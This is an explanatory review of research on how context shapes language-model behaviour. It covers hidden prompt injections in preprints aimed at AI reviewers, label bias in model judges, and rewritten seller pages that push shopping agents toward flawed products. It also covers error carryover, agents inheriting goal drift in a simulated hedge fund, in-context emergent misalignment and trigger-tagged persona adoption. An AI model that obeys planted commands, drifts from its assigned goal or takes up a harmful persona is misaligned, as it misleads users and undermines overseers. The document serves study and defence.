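In June 2025, readers found that several preprints contained planted commands for AI reviewers, in text that people couldn't see on the page but that software extracts along with the rest. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested how well such commands work, using 1,000 model-written reviews of papers from ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Very simple commands raised the acceptance rate to as much as 100%. But many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time without any hidden text, so a command could raise their rates by less than 5 percentage points.

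A small test in *Publish to Perish* (2025) had the same problem with one of the prompts found in real papers. GPT-4o gave two unaltered papers very high average scores, 8.3 and 8. With the hidden prompt, the reviews were still favourable but still listed weaknesses, although the prompt told the model not to. The researchers concluded they couldn't claim the prompt had worked.

Some high baseline scores may be fair rather than a result of lenient models. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) tested hidden text in papers that ICLR had rejected, and the unaltered versions already scored above the borderline for acceptance. The papers came from a preprint server, where authors often post a version improved after the rejection, and mostly post papers they think are strong.

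Hidden text may have a larger effect when the review score has room to rise. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) cites an increase from 5.34 to 7.99. In the paper's own tests, however, hidden prompts made no difference when the reviewer explicitly asked the model for criticism. The effect of an injection therefore depends partly on the reviewer's request, and is weaker when the reviewer asks for a list of flaws than for a score.

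Whether or not it works, ICLR's 2026 policy treats hiding instructions for language models as research misconduct, as *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) notes.

### Labels and opinions that move a judge

Text that contains no instruction can also change a model's verdict. *The Silent Judge* (2025) describes an experiment in which models chose the better of two responses. The researchers labelled one response as new (2025) and the other as old (1950), then swapped the labels without changing the responses. On a set of creative writing, the swap shifted GPT-4o's verdicts by 16% and Gemini's by 4% in favour of the response labelled new. When the labels named an author, models favoured a human over a language model and a language model over an unknown source. In GPT-4o, the label "expert" had the strongest effect.

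The models never mentioned the labels in their written justifications, so someone who read only those would not have noticed the problem. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), which covers more models and more kinds of label, also found that judges often changed their verdicts without acknowledging why. The shifts were larger on creative writing than on factual questions.

A label can be legitimate evidence if it is true. The date of an answer about tax law matters a great deal, and an expert's answer is more likely to be right, so a judge that can't check the facts has some reason to rely on these labels. But the date on a short story is a poor guide to its quality.

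Letting the judge check the work itself doesn't fully solve this. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), an agent had moved a database of 200 rows, and another agent had to judge the result. The judge inspected the database, confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived, and scored the work at 0.99. When its context also included a false opinion from a supposed expert that the work had failed, the judge again confirmed the 200 rows, but scored the work at 0.70 and failed it. The judge had just counted the rows, so the opinion should have carried little weight, and the lower score is hard to defend as sensible caution. This single illustrative case doesn't show how often false opinions sway judges that have checked the work.

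Style can also affect scores. *Grounded but Not Immune* cites earlier work in which model judges gave lower scores to answers that expressed uncertainty. Such a judge would favor answers that sound confident, whether or not the confidence was justified.

### Pages written to win a recommendation

Sellers have long adjusted their websites to rank higher in search results. Generative engine optimisation applies the same idea to AI systems. A company rewrites its pages so that a model will cite them or recommend its products. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) cites industry reporting that suggests firms already do this. It also cites evidence that authoritative language, quotations and statistics affect whether a source appears in a model's answer.

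Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeGEO*, tested whether such rewriting can get bad products recommended. They set up 600 cases in which an agent had to make recommendations, and used 22 methods to rewrite the sources a seller would control. The rewrites raised the rate at which the agent recommended a flawed product by up to 83.2 percentage points. The agent must therefore have recommended flawed products at most 16.8% of the time before the rewrite with the largest effect.

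Wen and colleagues studied only what happens after the agent has the rewritten text. A real seller would first have to get the agent to find and open the page, which would lower the overall rate. But sellers can also use websites they don't own. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* cites a finding that about 30% of the sources in AI answers to political questions were user-generated pages, where outsiders can often post. If the share is similar for shopping questions, a seller could plant a recommendation that seems to come from a customer.

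A simple warning to the model helps against the crudest manipulation. *E-GEO* (2025) matched 13,746 shopping queries with Amazon listings and tested rewritten listings on five AI systems. An automatic optimiser that repeatedly improved the rewriting instructions beat all 15 strategies the researchers had written by hand. When the researchers added a short clause to the recommending model's prompt that flagged questionable content, openly manipulative text put a listing at a disadvantage, and the optimiser moved towards ordinary, non-manipulative prose.

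A product listing can be false without looking manipulative. If it claims twice the real battery life in ordinary prose, the agent can't tell that the claim is wrong without another source. Not every rewritten listing is contamination, since a seller may only add accurate measurements that were missing. Counting how often the agent picks a rewritten product can't separate these cases, which is why Wen and colleagues chose products with known flaws.

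## The model's own earlier answers and mistakes

A model also reads text it wrote itself, such as its earlier answers in a chat or the record of its previous steps as an agent. It needs much of this text to keep track of what it has already done, but some of it will contain mistakes.

A mistake can affect later steps in two ways. The model may carry it forward, for example by using a wrong total from step 9 in a budget at step 15. It may also become more likely to make new mistakes, which researchers call self-conditioning. Researchers have to measure the two effects separately, because a model that correctly adds 10 to a wrong total has carried an error forward without making a new one.

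### How errors add up over many steps

Suppose first that mistakes have no effect on later steps. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it gets t steps right in a row with probability

p^t.

The horizon, H, is the number of steps at which this probability falls to a chosen success rate, s. Setting p^H = s and taking logarithms gives

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9%, it can complete about 693 with the same odds. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this calculation to argue that short tests can make progress look slower than it is. The improvement hardly shows on a single question, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long.

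People often use the same formula to argue that agents must fail on long tasks. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) gives a counterexample in which a model worked through MD5, a standard checksum, in 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. A single wrong bit would normally spoil the checksum, so even a 50% chance of success requires about 99.65% accuracy per call. Sampling basic operations several times and taking the most common answer made the process reliable. If a model errs 1% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority of three samples errs only about 0.03% of the time, which raises the chance of 196 correct steps from 14% to 94%.

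The formula assumes that p stays constant and that a single mistake ruins the task. To see what self-conditioning changes, take an invented task of 100 steps on which a model errs 1% of the time. In one version the error rate stays at 1%, and in the other it rises to 10% after the first error. The chance that the model reaches step i without an error is 0.99^(i−1), so the expected number of errors in the second version is

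Σ [0.01 · 0.99^(i−1) + 0.10 · (1 − 0.99^(i−1))] = 10 − 9(1 − 0.99^100) ≈ 4.3,

where the sum runs over the 100 steps.

| | Error rate stays at 1% | Error rate rises to 10% after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of errors | 1.0 | 4.3 |
| Chance of no errors | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Chance of at most two errors | 92% | 45% |

The chance of a perfect run is the same in both versions because self-conditioning only begins after the first error. If one error ruins the task, as in a checksum, self-conditioning doesn't affect the model's chance of success. It matters when an agent can recover from some errors. A programming agent that could fix up to two mistakes would succeed 92% of the time in the first version and 45% in the second.

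### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested for self-conditioning with a task that is easy at every step. They gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user gave a word, and the model had to look up its number, add it to a running total and reply with the new total. If the total was 57 and the next word was "doubt", worth −64, the right answer was −7. The model didn't need outside knowledge or a plan, since the dictionary stayed in its context and the user chose the words.

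The tested models came from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, had 4 to 32 billion parameters, and answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were almost always right on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. The models rarely failed when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add two, so the difficulty came from keeping the total up to date while doing both.

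A constant accuracy of about 95.5% would also produce a horizon of 15 turns, so the early failures alone don't show that accuracy was falling. The researchers therefore measured turn accuracy, which is how often the model changes the total by the right amount, whether or not the previous total was right. Turn accuracy fell as the conversation went on.

Accuracy could have fallen because the context grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones in the same format and controlled what share were wrong. (Text inserted as if the model had written it is called prefill.) They then measured accuracy at turn 100, keeping the histories the same length.

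Even with an error-free history, the smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, which is the effect of length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. The paper reports these results only in charts, so the direction of the effect is clearer than its size.

Larger models were much less affected by length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy also fell as the researchers added errors to the history, so greater size did not eliminate self-conditioning.

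Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and larger models are better at it. On the Bayesian account, a history full of wrong totals is evidence that the writer makes mistakes, so another wrong total becomes more likely. By the same reasoning, a context that shows harmful conduct already under way would make more of it likely.

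Errors also affect later text in longer answers. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) varied how much of a model's earlier text was correct and measured the accuracy of what the model wrote next. The correctness of the whole earlier text had roughly twice the effect of the correctness of the last ten items. This suggests that models respond to the general quality of what they have written as well as to the most recent lines. Accuracy also fell as the text grew longer, even when the share of errors stayed the same.

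Evidence from realistic agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated records of failed runs on three benchmarks for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes until the run broke down. They estimate that something similar to self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions that require research and tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a simulated home). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results. We can't tell from a finished transcript whether its earlier failures caused this or it simply had no better idea.

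### Reasoning, self-checking and shorter histories

The effect disappeared when Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with thinking mode on, which makes them reason before each answer. The models' accuracy at turn 100 was then about the same whatever the share of errors in the history, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

There are two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which trains these models to reason, rewards correct answers and may weaken their tendency to continue a text in the most likely way. The program also deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, which left less of the model's own text to imitate. The researchers read the reasoning and found that the models never referred to their earlier answers.

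The result may not apply to every task. The running total depends only on the dictionary and the words the user has named, which are all still in the context, so a model can ignore its earlier answers and recalculate the total. An agent that has spent 40 steps editing a program can't ignore its earlier edits in the same way, because they have changed the files it is working on.

Asking an ordinary model to think step by step did not work as well. Gemma3 models that reasoned this way still made more errors when their history contained errors. The researchers had to leave the earlier reasoning in the history, because models whose history contained only bare answers copied that format too and stopped reasoning after a few turns, even when still prompted to reason.

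**Self-checking.** In another test, the models were instructed to check their previous total, and recalculate the whole sum if necessary, before adding the next number. This helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows and their accuracy collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models hardly improved, and they often made mistakes in the check itself.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, similarly concludes that models don't reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves without outside feedback, and sometimes make it worse. It also describes a hypothesis that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which are especially hard to find through self-correction. If so, better models won't necessarily be better at checking their own work. An outside signal, such as a failed software test, can help because it gives the model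 information it didn't have.

**Shorter histories.** Sinha and colleagues also tested Gemma3-12B with only the most recent turns kept in its context. The smaller this sliding window was, the longer the model went without a mistake. The method suits a running sum because the last total contains everything the model needs from its earlier answers. It would work much less well for a coding task if the user had stated an important requirement 50 turns earlier.

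A sliding window also keeps the most recent mistakes in the context. *LEAD* (2026) compared shortening the context with splitting the task into isolated steps, and found that isolation made long runs more reliable than shortening did. But a model working on a fully isolated step can't detect an error in the previous one. The paper's method therefore keeps a little nearby context and checks each step by looking a short way ahead.

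Sampling several answers and taking a majority vote barely helped in the running-sum task, although it had worked for MD5. Voting can only remove errors that vary between samples. If a model misreads its history the same way each time, the majority answer will be wrong.

### How a wrong count persists

The running-sum experiment measured new mistakes. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, looked more closely at how an old one carries forward. He had Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, process a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, the model had to

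- write a counter that went up by one each time
- copy the record's code
- add two numbers
- copy a random token
- report any code it had already seen as a duplicate.

The model's own answers stayed in its history. In 20 runs on each of two machines, 16,000 steps in all, the counter was never wrong. This is consistent with the failures in the running-sum task, since adding one to the last number is much easier than looking up a value and adding it.

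Serval then introduced an error at about step 100 of each run by adding 10 to the counter in the model's latest answer, and let the run continue. In all 20 runs, the model was still counting from the wrong value 16 to 20 steps later. In a second set of runs, each later message began with a reminder of the last correct value, and the model returned to the right count within two steps in every run.

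In the first set of runs, the model made no new mistakes. The task had asked it to carry the previous value forward, and it correctly added one at each step. According to Serval, the model may have treated the previous value as authoritative, followed a "previous plus one" rule or simply continued a pattern. The result shows that a wrong value can persist indefinitely without any self-conditioning.

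Irrelevant text can also cause mistakes that persist after the text is gone. When Serval put a block of irrelevant prose and invented codes before each record, the counter failed in all 20 runs on both machines, but errors in adding the two numbers did not clearly increase. Each block appeared only in the current message, but the wrong count stayed in the history, and the model rarely recovered from it. On one machine, 5,072 of the 8,000 lines had the wrong count.

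In a further experiment, Serval kept inserting the irrelevant block and tried to repair the counter. Each condition had 20 runs of 200 steps:

| Text added to the irrelevant block | Runs with a counter error | Lines with a wrong counter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15 | 37% |
| The correct count, in every message | 0 | 0% |
| Neutral text of the same length, in every message | 19 | 43% |
| The correct count, once, after the first error | 15 | 21% |

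The neutral text shows that the added length did not repair the counter. The single reminder was unreliable because it added only one correct statement to a long history of wrong ones. In 5 of the 15 runs where the model received one, it continued from its own wrong value and never returned to the right one. In 8 others it counted correctly for at least five steps, but in half of those it later went wrong again.

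The reminders came from a program that tracked the true count. A deployed system could easily count records the same way, but no program can give an agent the true size of the garden-robot market. More text doesn't always help, either. Repeating the task's rules before every record led to errors in recognising duplicates within 25 steps in every run, though there were only 12 runs.

Serval also found that a model can get worse late in a run even when its history contains no mistakes. Errors in recognising duplicates became more common after step 200. He recounted them using only the steps up to and including each run's first error of any kind, so that the history was always correct. On one machine there were 3 errors in 2,682 steps before step 200 and 5 in 385 afterwards, and the numbers were similar on the other machine. There were few errors, and the later steps included harder cases, in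 which the model had to recognise a code from up to 300 steps earlier. Still, the results are a reason not to attribute every late decline to self-conditioning.

All of this evidence comes from one family of small models on one artificial task in French. Serval did not test the models' thinking mode, which might have changed the results.

### Tasks that the user reveals piece by piece

People often leave out details at first and add them when they see what the model has produced. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* by splitting complete instructions into pieces they call shards. The first shard gives the general request, and each later turn adds one detail.

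Suppose a user asks how many tiles they need for a kitchen floor. In later messages, they give the size of the floor, the size of the tiles and the area under a fixed cabinet, which needs no tiles. A model that assumed a common tile size in its first answer may keep using it after the user gives the real one. By the last turn, the model has all the information a single complete message would have given it, along with its own earlier guesses.

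Laban and colleagues ran more than 200,000 simulated conversations on six kinds of task. In these conversations, models did 39% worse on average than when they received the whole instruction at once. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots become dramatically less reliable in longer conversations, new study finds*, even the study's best models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did 30 to 40% worse.

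The researchers divided the decline into a loss of aptitude (roughly how well a model does in its best runs) and a rise in unreliability (the gap between its best and worst runs). finisky reports in a blog post about the study, *ICLR 2026 Outstanding Paper*, that aptitude fell by about 15% and unreliability rose by 112%. The models could still solve most of the tasks when a conversation went well, but conversations went badly much more often.

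Laban and colleagues observed that models often made assumptions in early turns, attempted a full solution too soon and then relied on it too heavily. The models also tended to neglect information from the middle of the conversation, so the 39% figure doesn't measure the effect of earlier answers alone. Measuring that effect requires removing the models' answers while keeping the user's messages.

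Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, replaced each earlier answer with a short placeholder in 103 of the study's mathematics problems, and the models recovered part of the accuracy they had lost. In some of the recovered cases, the model had invented a detail in an early turn and used it in every later turn. In others, it had carried over faulty reasoning and concluded that the problem was impossible.

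This is good evidence that the earlier answers caused some of the errors, because the correct solutions are known and the user's messages were the same in both conditions. The placeholder also shortened the context, which may account for some of the recovery, but probably not much, because these conversations were short. The recovery was only partial, so splitting up the instruction must have caused some of the decline in other ways.

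### Earlier answers in real conversations

In simulated conversations of this kind, every turn adds to a single task. Real users change the subject, ask for revisions and refer back to what the model wrote. Huang and colleagues therefore also took 350 real conversations from two public collections and had four models answer the users' messages again with different parts of the history removed. Another model, GPT-5, compared the answers.

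When the researchers cut each earlier answer down to a one-sentence summary, three of the four models answered about as well as they did with the full history, or better. Keeping only the last exchange worked about as well. Removing the whole history made the answers much worse. So little history was enough partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages could stand alone, such as a request to describe an imaginary film by a different director.

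In this comparison, the earlier answers came from the original logs, so the models were mostly continuing other models' work. The researchers repeated part of the test with each model's own answers in the history. In that test, a history with only the user's messages often worked as well as the full history, though GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-4B still gave better answers when they could see their earlier ones. Earlier answers therefore help some models overall, even if they also cause mistakes.

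To count those mistakes, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 read 729 responses by GPT-5.2 in 150 conversations. It flagged 104 responses (14.3%), spread over 59 conversations, as clearly harmed by material from an earlier answer, a problem the researchers call context pollution.

| Type of pollution | What happens | Responses |
|---|---|---|
| Intent override | The model continues an earlier task or assumption after the user has changed it | 39 |
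| Code carryover | Faulty or unsuitable code reappears | 30 |
| Factual carryover | A false claim reappears as fact | 27 |
| Reasoning carryover | A wordy or faulty style of reasoning reappears | 6 |
| Formula carryover | A formula reappears where it doesn't apply | 1 |

The listed responses add up to 103, one short of the reported total.

In one example, a user had GPT-5.2 write code to plot data with UMAP, then asked it to use t-SNE instead. The new code kept a distance setting from the old code. Huang and colleagues count this as a bug, and GPT-5.2 left the setting out when they removed its earlier answers. But a comment in the new code described the setting as suitable for binary data, so GPT-5.2 may have kept it on purpose.

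In a clearer case, Qwen3-4B wrote a paper about novels with child narrators and included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which both have adult narrators. When the user then asked for an abstract of a different text, the model listed both novels again. It did not make this mistake when its earlier answer was not in the context.

These examples suggest that 14.3% is a rough estimate. The researchers checked only some of the flagged responses by hand, and it can be hard to tell harmful carryover from ordinary continuity. Even so, GPT-5.2 was reasoning before it answered, so reasoning evidently doesn't stop a model from carrying old material into new answers, though it did remove self-conditioning in the running-sum task.

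### What the filler test can show

Huang and colleagues tested whether the pollution came from the content of the earlier answers or only from the length of the context. For the 96 responses in the three most common categories, they replaced every earlier answer with filler of the same length, either Wikipedia passages or unrelated code. GPT-5.2 then answered again, and Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged none of the new responses. The researchers conclude that the content of the earlier answers causes the pollution.

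The drop from 96 to 0 isn't decisive, because the test has two problems. First, the researchers reran only responses that the judge had already flagged. GPT-5.2's answers vary between attempts and the judge makes mistakes, so some flags would have disappeared anyway. In the extreme case where each response had a 14.3% chance of being flagged regardless of its history, rerunning the 96 would produce only about 14 flags. Nobody reran them with the original history, so the number to compare with 0 could be anywhere from about 14 to 96.

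Chance alone wouldn't reduce the number to zero, but the second problem could. The judge's instructions define pollution as harm from the model's own earlier answers, and the filler had replaced those answers. Even if the long filler had made GPT-5.2 write bad code, the judge would have had no reason to call it pollution. The result was therefore almost certain before the test began, so we can learn little from it about the effect of length.

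The filler wasn't neutral either. One reply from GPT-5.2 included an apology for its earlier answers, which it described as "unrelated garbage text". The model had detected a problem with the history, which may have made it rely on the history less.

A better test would keep the earlier answers and correct only the mistakes in them, as Sinha and colleagues did when they gave models an error-free history. It would rerun all 729 responses several times with each version of the history and score them in a way that doesn't depend on the history, such as by running the code to see whether it works.

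### Retrying with a failed attempt in view

When an agent fails at a task, many systems let it try again with the failed attempt still in its context. Seeing what didn't work might help the agent, but it might also lead the agent to repeat the mistake. *Why Retrying Fails* (Yang, 2026) quotes a report from practitioners about agents that kept using the same faulty web address after it had failed.

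Yang proposes a simple model of retries. An agent succeeds on its first attempt with probability p0. If it fails, the failed attempt contaminates its context, and it succeeds on each later attempt with a lower probability, p1. To fail K times in a row, it has to fail once with a clean context and K − 1 times with a contaminated one. The chance that it succeeds within K attempts is therefore

p0 + (1 − p0)[1 − (1 − p1)^(K−1)].

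Yang applies this to Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the problems in the SWE-bench Verified test on its first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If the attempts had been independent and equally likely to succeed, it would have solved 98.6% within three. Setting p0 = 0.761 and solving for p1 gives 0.113. On this reading, one failure cuts the agent's chance of success on the next attempt from 76.1% to 11.3%.

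Yang reports that the formula fits the data with an error of less than 0.001, but this is weak evidence for the formula. The first figure fixes p0, and p1 can then be chosen to match the only other figure. Some value of p1 between zero and p0 would have fit any second figure from 76.1% to 98.6% equally well.

The data also fit an explanation with no contamination at all. Suppose the agent always solves 73% of the problems, and solves each of the other 27% with a probability of 11.3% on every attempt, whatever is in its context. It then solves

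0.73 + 0.27 × 0.113 ≈ 76.1%

on the first attempt, and

0.73 + 0.27 × (1 − 0.887³) ≈ 81.2%

within three. The later attempts succeed less often because only the hard problems are left.

More attempts wouldn't help decide between the two explanations, because both give the same share of problems still unsolved after K attempts, for every K, apart from rounding. That share is 0.239 × 0.887^(K−1) in Yang's model and 0.27 × 0.887^K in the alternative.

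Yang's own data show how much differences in difficulty between problems can matter. Two other coding agents, USEagent and OpenHands, started each attempt afresh, so earlier failures could not affect later attempts. USEagent solved 33.2% of problems on one attempt and 49.5% within five. If all the problems had been equally hard, five independent attempts would have solved 86.7%. OpenHands solved 44.1% within five attempts, compared with an expected 79.0%. Yang attributes these gaps to some problems being harder than others, but does not allow for this in Verdent's results.

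The paper also calculates that clearing the context before each retry would let Verdent solve 21% more problems. The calculation assumes that a clean attempt would succeed 76.1% of the time on problems the agent had just failed. If those problems are simply harder, clearing the context might make no difference.

It could even do harm. In the model, a failed attempt always lowers the chance of success, but some methods use failed attempts to raise it. *The Horizon Gap* describes Reflexion, in which an agent turns a failed attempt into written feedback and reads it before trying again. Whether this works probably depends on whether the agent knows why it failed, for example from an error message.

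Researchers could settle the question for a given agent by having it retry problems it has just failed, each several times with the failed attempt in the context and several times with a clean context.

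## Goals and conduct the model picks up from its context

Sometimes an agent takes over work that another agent began. Suppose the company in the garden-robot task hands the half-finished memo to a new agent. The old agent had instructions to assess the market neutrally, but across 30 steps it left out every source that was bad news for garden robots. Nobody has told the new agent to leave those sources out, but it may keep doing so because the record shows that the memo has been written that way so far.

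The Bayesian account applies here if c is a way of behaving, such as "report both sides" or "argue for the robots". Each one-sided step is more probable if the writer is arguing for the robots, so 30 such steps can outweigh one sentence in the system prompt. Self-conditioning on ordinary errors may work the same way, but it leads to more errors, whereas a model that picks up a goal can pursue it competently.

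Reasoning already in the context can strongly affect what a model does next. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment that combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another, which had ended in a different action, and then made the model choose immediately. Across 396 such pairs, the model gave the action from the inserted reasoning an average probability of 60% to 67%, and the action that belonged to the prompt only 13% to 17%. This held even when only the first tenth of the reasoning was inserted. Some of the effect may come from facts the reasoning mentioned about the other decision, rather than from imitation.

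### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

Goal drift is an agent's gradual departure from its assigned goal. In 2025, Arike and co-authors built a simulated hedge fund to measure it, and their results suggested that drifting agents were mostly continuing the pattern of their earlier actions. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in the same environment.

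In the main test, the system prompt tells the agent to maximise profit. The agent can buy stocks that serve this goal or stocks that lower emissions, but none that do both. Outside messages push it towards the other goal. In one, a scientist reports heavy metals in the groundwater near the company's facilities. If the agent starts to drift, it receives further messages praising the change.

Menon and colleagues compute drift at each step as

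drift = 0.5 − 0.5 · (S − M) / T,

where S is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, M is the money in stocks that work against it, and T is the total budget. When the agent has invested everything, this is just M/T. An agent with 30% of its money in the wrong stocks has a drift of 0.3.

Pressure alone had almost no effect on the newer models, which stayed near zero for 30 steps, while the older GPT-4o-mini drifted. The researchers then took one 30-step run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model continue it for 10 steps. The table shows the results beside those of two further tests:

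| Model | After taking over from GPT-4o-mini | Adopts a new goal after its own earlier trades | Follows the system prompt over the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Recovers | Yes | Always |
| GPT-5-mini | Recovers | Yes | Always |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, thinking | Usually sees the right goal, recovers only partly | Yes | Rarely |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Drifts further | Yes | Rarely |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Usually sees the right goal, recovers only partly | Yes | More often than without thinking |
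| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Some drift | No | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | Drifts further | No | Third most often |

Part of the inherited drift may be inertia. A model that takes over also inherits the portfolio, so its drift score stays above zero until it sells the wrong stocks. In a related test, GPT-4o-mini was told to minimise emissions for a while and then switch to pursuing profit. Newer models took control 10 steps after the switch was due. Most of them put new money into profitable stocks but kept the stocks they had inherited.

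Menon and colleagues count leaving old holdings alone as drift because the system prompt explicitly told the agent to use its whole budget, including stocks it already held. Without that instruction, GPT-5-mini no longer recovered fully in the main test. But an agent that does this hasn't necessarily adopted the old goal. An experimenter could measure how much the record itself contributes by starting a model with the same portfolio but no record of the trades behind it.

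The test in the third column of the table has less of this problem, because it counts only a nearly complete change of goal. Each model traded for profit for 15 steps. The researchers then changed the goal in the original system prompt to minimising emissions, and left the model's own trades in the context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept trading for profit.

**The instruction hierarchy.** In the last test, the system prompt asked for profit, and the next user message asked for lower emissions. How well a model followed the system prompt in this test poorly predicted whether it resisted drift. Qwen3-235B ranked third at following the system prompt but readily inherited drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user message, but they reliably changed goals when the researchers rewrote the system prompt.

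Eight models, counting GPT-4o-mini, are too few to measure a correlation well. There is also reason to expect a weak correlation, because a list of past trades, like the $4.8 billion figure, contains no instructions for a model to rank.

Drift also depended on the task. Menon and colleagues simulated an emergency room in which the system prompt told the agent to put insured patients first, while outside pressure pushed it to put the sickest first. When models took over from GPT-4o-mini under this pressure, only Qwen3-235B still showed notable drift. The researchers suspect this is because sorting a queue is easier than managing a portfolio. The agent's own values could also have affected the result, since drift here meant putting the sickest patients first, which many people would consider right.

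### Bad advice as an example to follow

A model can also pick up a general standard of conduct from a few narrow examples. Researchers first saw this when models trained further on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. They call this emergent misalignment. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, credit Afonin and colleagues with showing that examples in the context can produce it without any change to the weights. Afonin and colleagues explain the effect as a conflict between safety and following the context.

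Liu and colleagues tested whether reading harmful text is enough to make a model give misaligned answers. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro eight answers that gave reckless financial advice, either as question-and-answer examples with an empty slot for the next answer or as quoted documents to consult. The model then answered 64 questions, most of them not about finance. Claude Opus 4.8 scored the model's answers, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent and scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

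Across ten sets of examples, 30.6% of answers were misaligned after the question-and-answer version and 0.6% after the documents. When the examples gave reckless advice about extreme sports, the rates were 32.3% and 0.8%. The difference hardly shrank on the 35 questions unrelated to money, danger, health or crime. When asked about feeling isolated after a move abroad, the model that had read the question-and-answer examples recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home.

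To find out what made the difference, Liu and colleagues presented one set of financial answers in eight ways, including these:

| How the harmful answers appear | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Question-and-answer examples, empty slot at the end | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as negative examples | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labelled as case reports | 0.8% |
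| Log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue its style | 52.3% |
| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

The instruction had no effect when the documents contained sound advice, so misalignment required both harmful content and a cue to continue it. The last two rows are less surprising because the model was told to continue in the style of reckless advice, so it was partly just following instructions. The 37.5% result is more interesting because nobody asked the model to imitate the examples.

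In a comparison more relevant to deployed chat systems, Liu and colleagues put the harmful answers into real earlier assistant turns, with no instruction to continue them. At most 4.8% of Gemini's answers to a new set of 35 questions were misaligned, compared with between 53% and 68% when they wrote the examples out in a single message. A conversation in which the model has already given some bad advice therefore seems far less risky than a prompt that lists bad advice as a pattern to complete.

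With the instruction added, Gemini continued the pattern whether the harmful text was in its own turns or in tool output. Some models evidently use the role label, since Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 35.2% of the time after financial advice in its own turns, but 1.0% of the time after the same advice in tool output. The rates for Gemini in this test are probably too low, because a person checked 11 of its answers under the instruction and judged all 11 misaligned, while Opus 4.8 had flagged only 2.

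**Number of examples.** More examples did not make Gemini worse. When the examples gave harmful financial advice, about 40% of its scored answers were misaligned after two, four or eight examples, 27% after 16 and 8% after 64, as refusals became more common. The rate should have risen if each example only added evidence that the speaker was reckless. A longer list may also make it more obvious that the advice is harmful. But these figures come from a single set of examples, so the particular examples added later could also explain the drop.

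**Other models.** Given the financial examples, Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers 10.9% of the time and Kimi K2.5 1.6% of the time. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave none in 32 answers each, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 9%. Several smaller open models showed no consistent effect, even with 128 examples. Harmful text can therefore cause in-context emergent misalignment with certain models and prompts, but it doesn't generally do so.

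### Changes in the assistant's character

Context can change how a model behaves even when it contains no bad conduct. In *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, Berczi, Kim and colleagues gave models questions and answers with harmless facts about Adolf Hitler's life, written in the first person. In one answer, the speaker says he was born in Austria near the German border. The researchers then asked for the model's name, birthplace, parents and year of birth.

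After about six facts, Llama 3.3 70B answered as Hitler half the time, and after 15 it nearly always did. Its average alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53. On a broader set of 38 questions, the score fell less, from about 91 to 74. The share of answers given as Hitler followed the S-shaped curve that Bigelow and colleagues' formula predicts, with a crossover point, N*, of about six facts.

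The persona has to be one that the model knows well. Lists of German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names changed models' behaviour when researchers used them for training, but had essentially no effect in the context, even with 90 examples. Models also differ in which characters they pick up. The Hitler facts affected GPT-4.1 less than Llama, but a single example made 44% of GPT-4.1's answers match the murderous Terminator of the 1984 film.

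A model can also adopt a character only when something in the prompt triggers it. Berczi and colleagues put tags around the Hitler facts and mixed them with an equal number of untagged answers from an ordinary AI assistant. Llama then answered as Hitler when the question had the tags and stayed closer to the ordinary assistant when it didn't. A tester who used only untagged questions could easily miss the problem.

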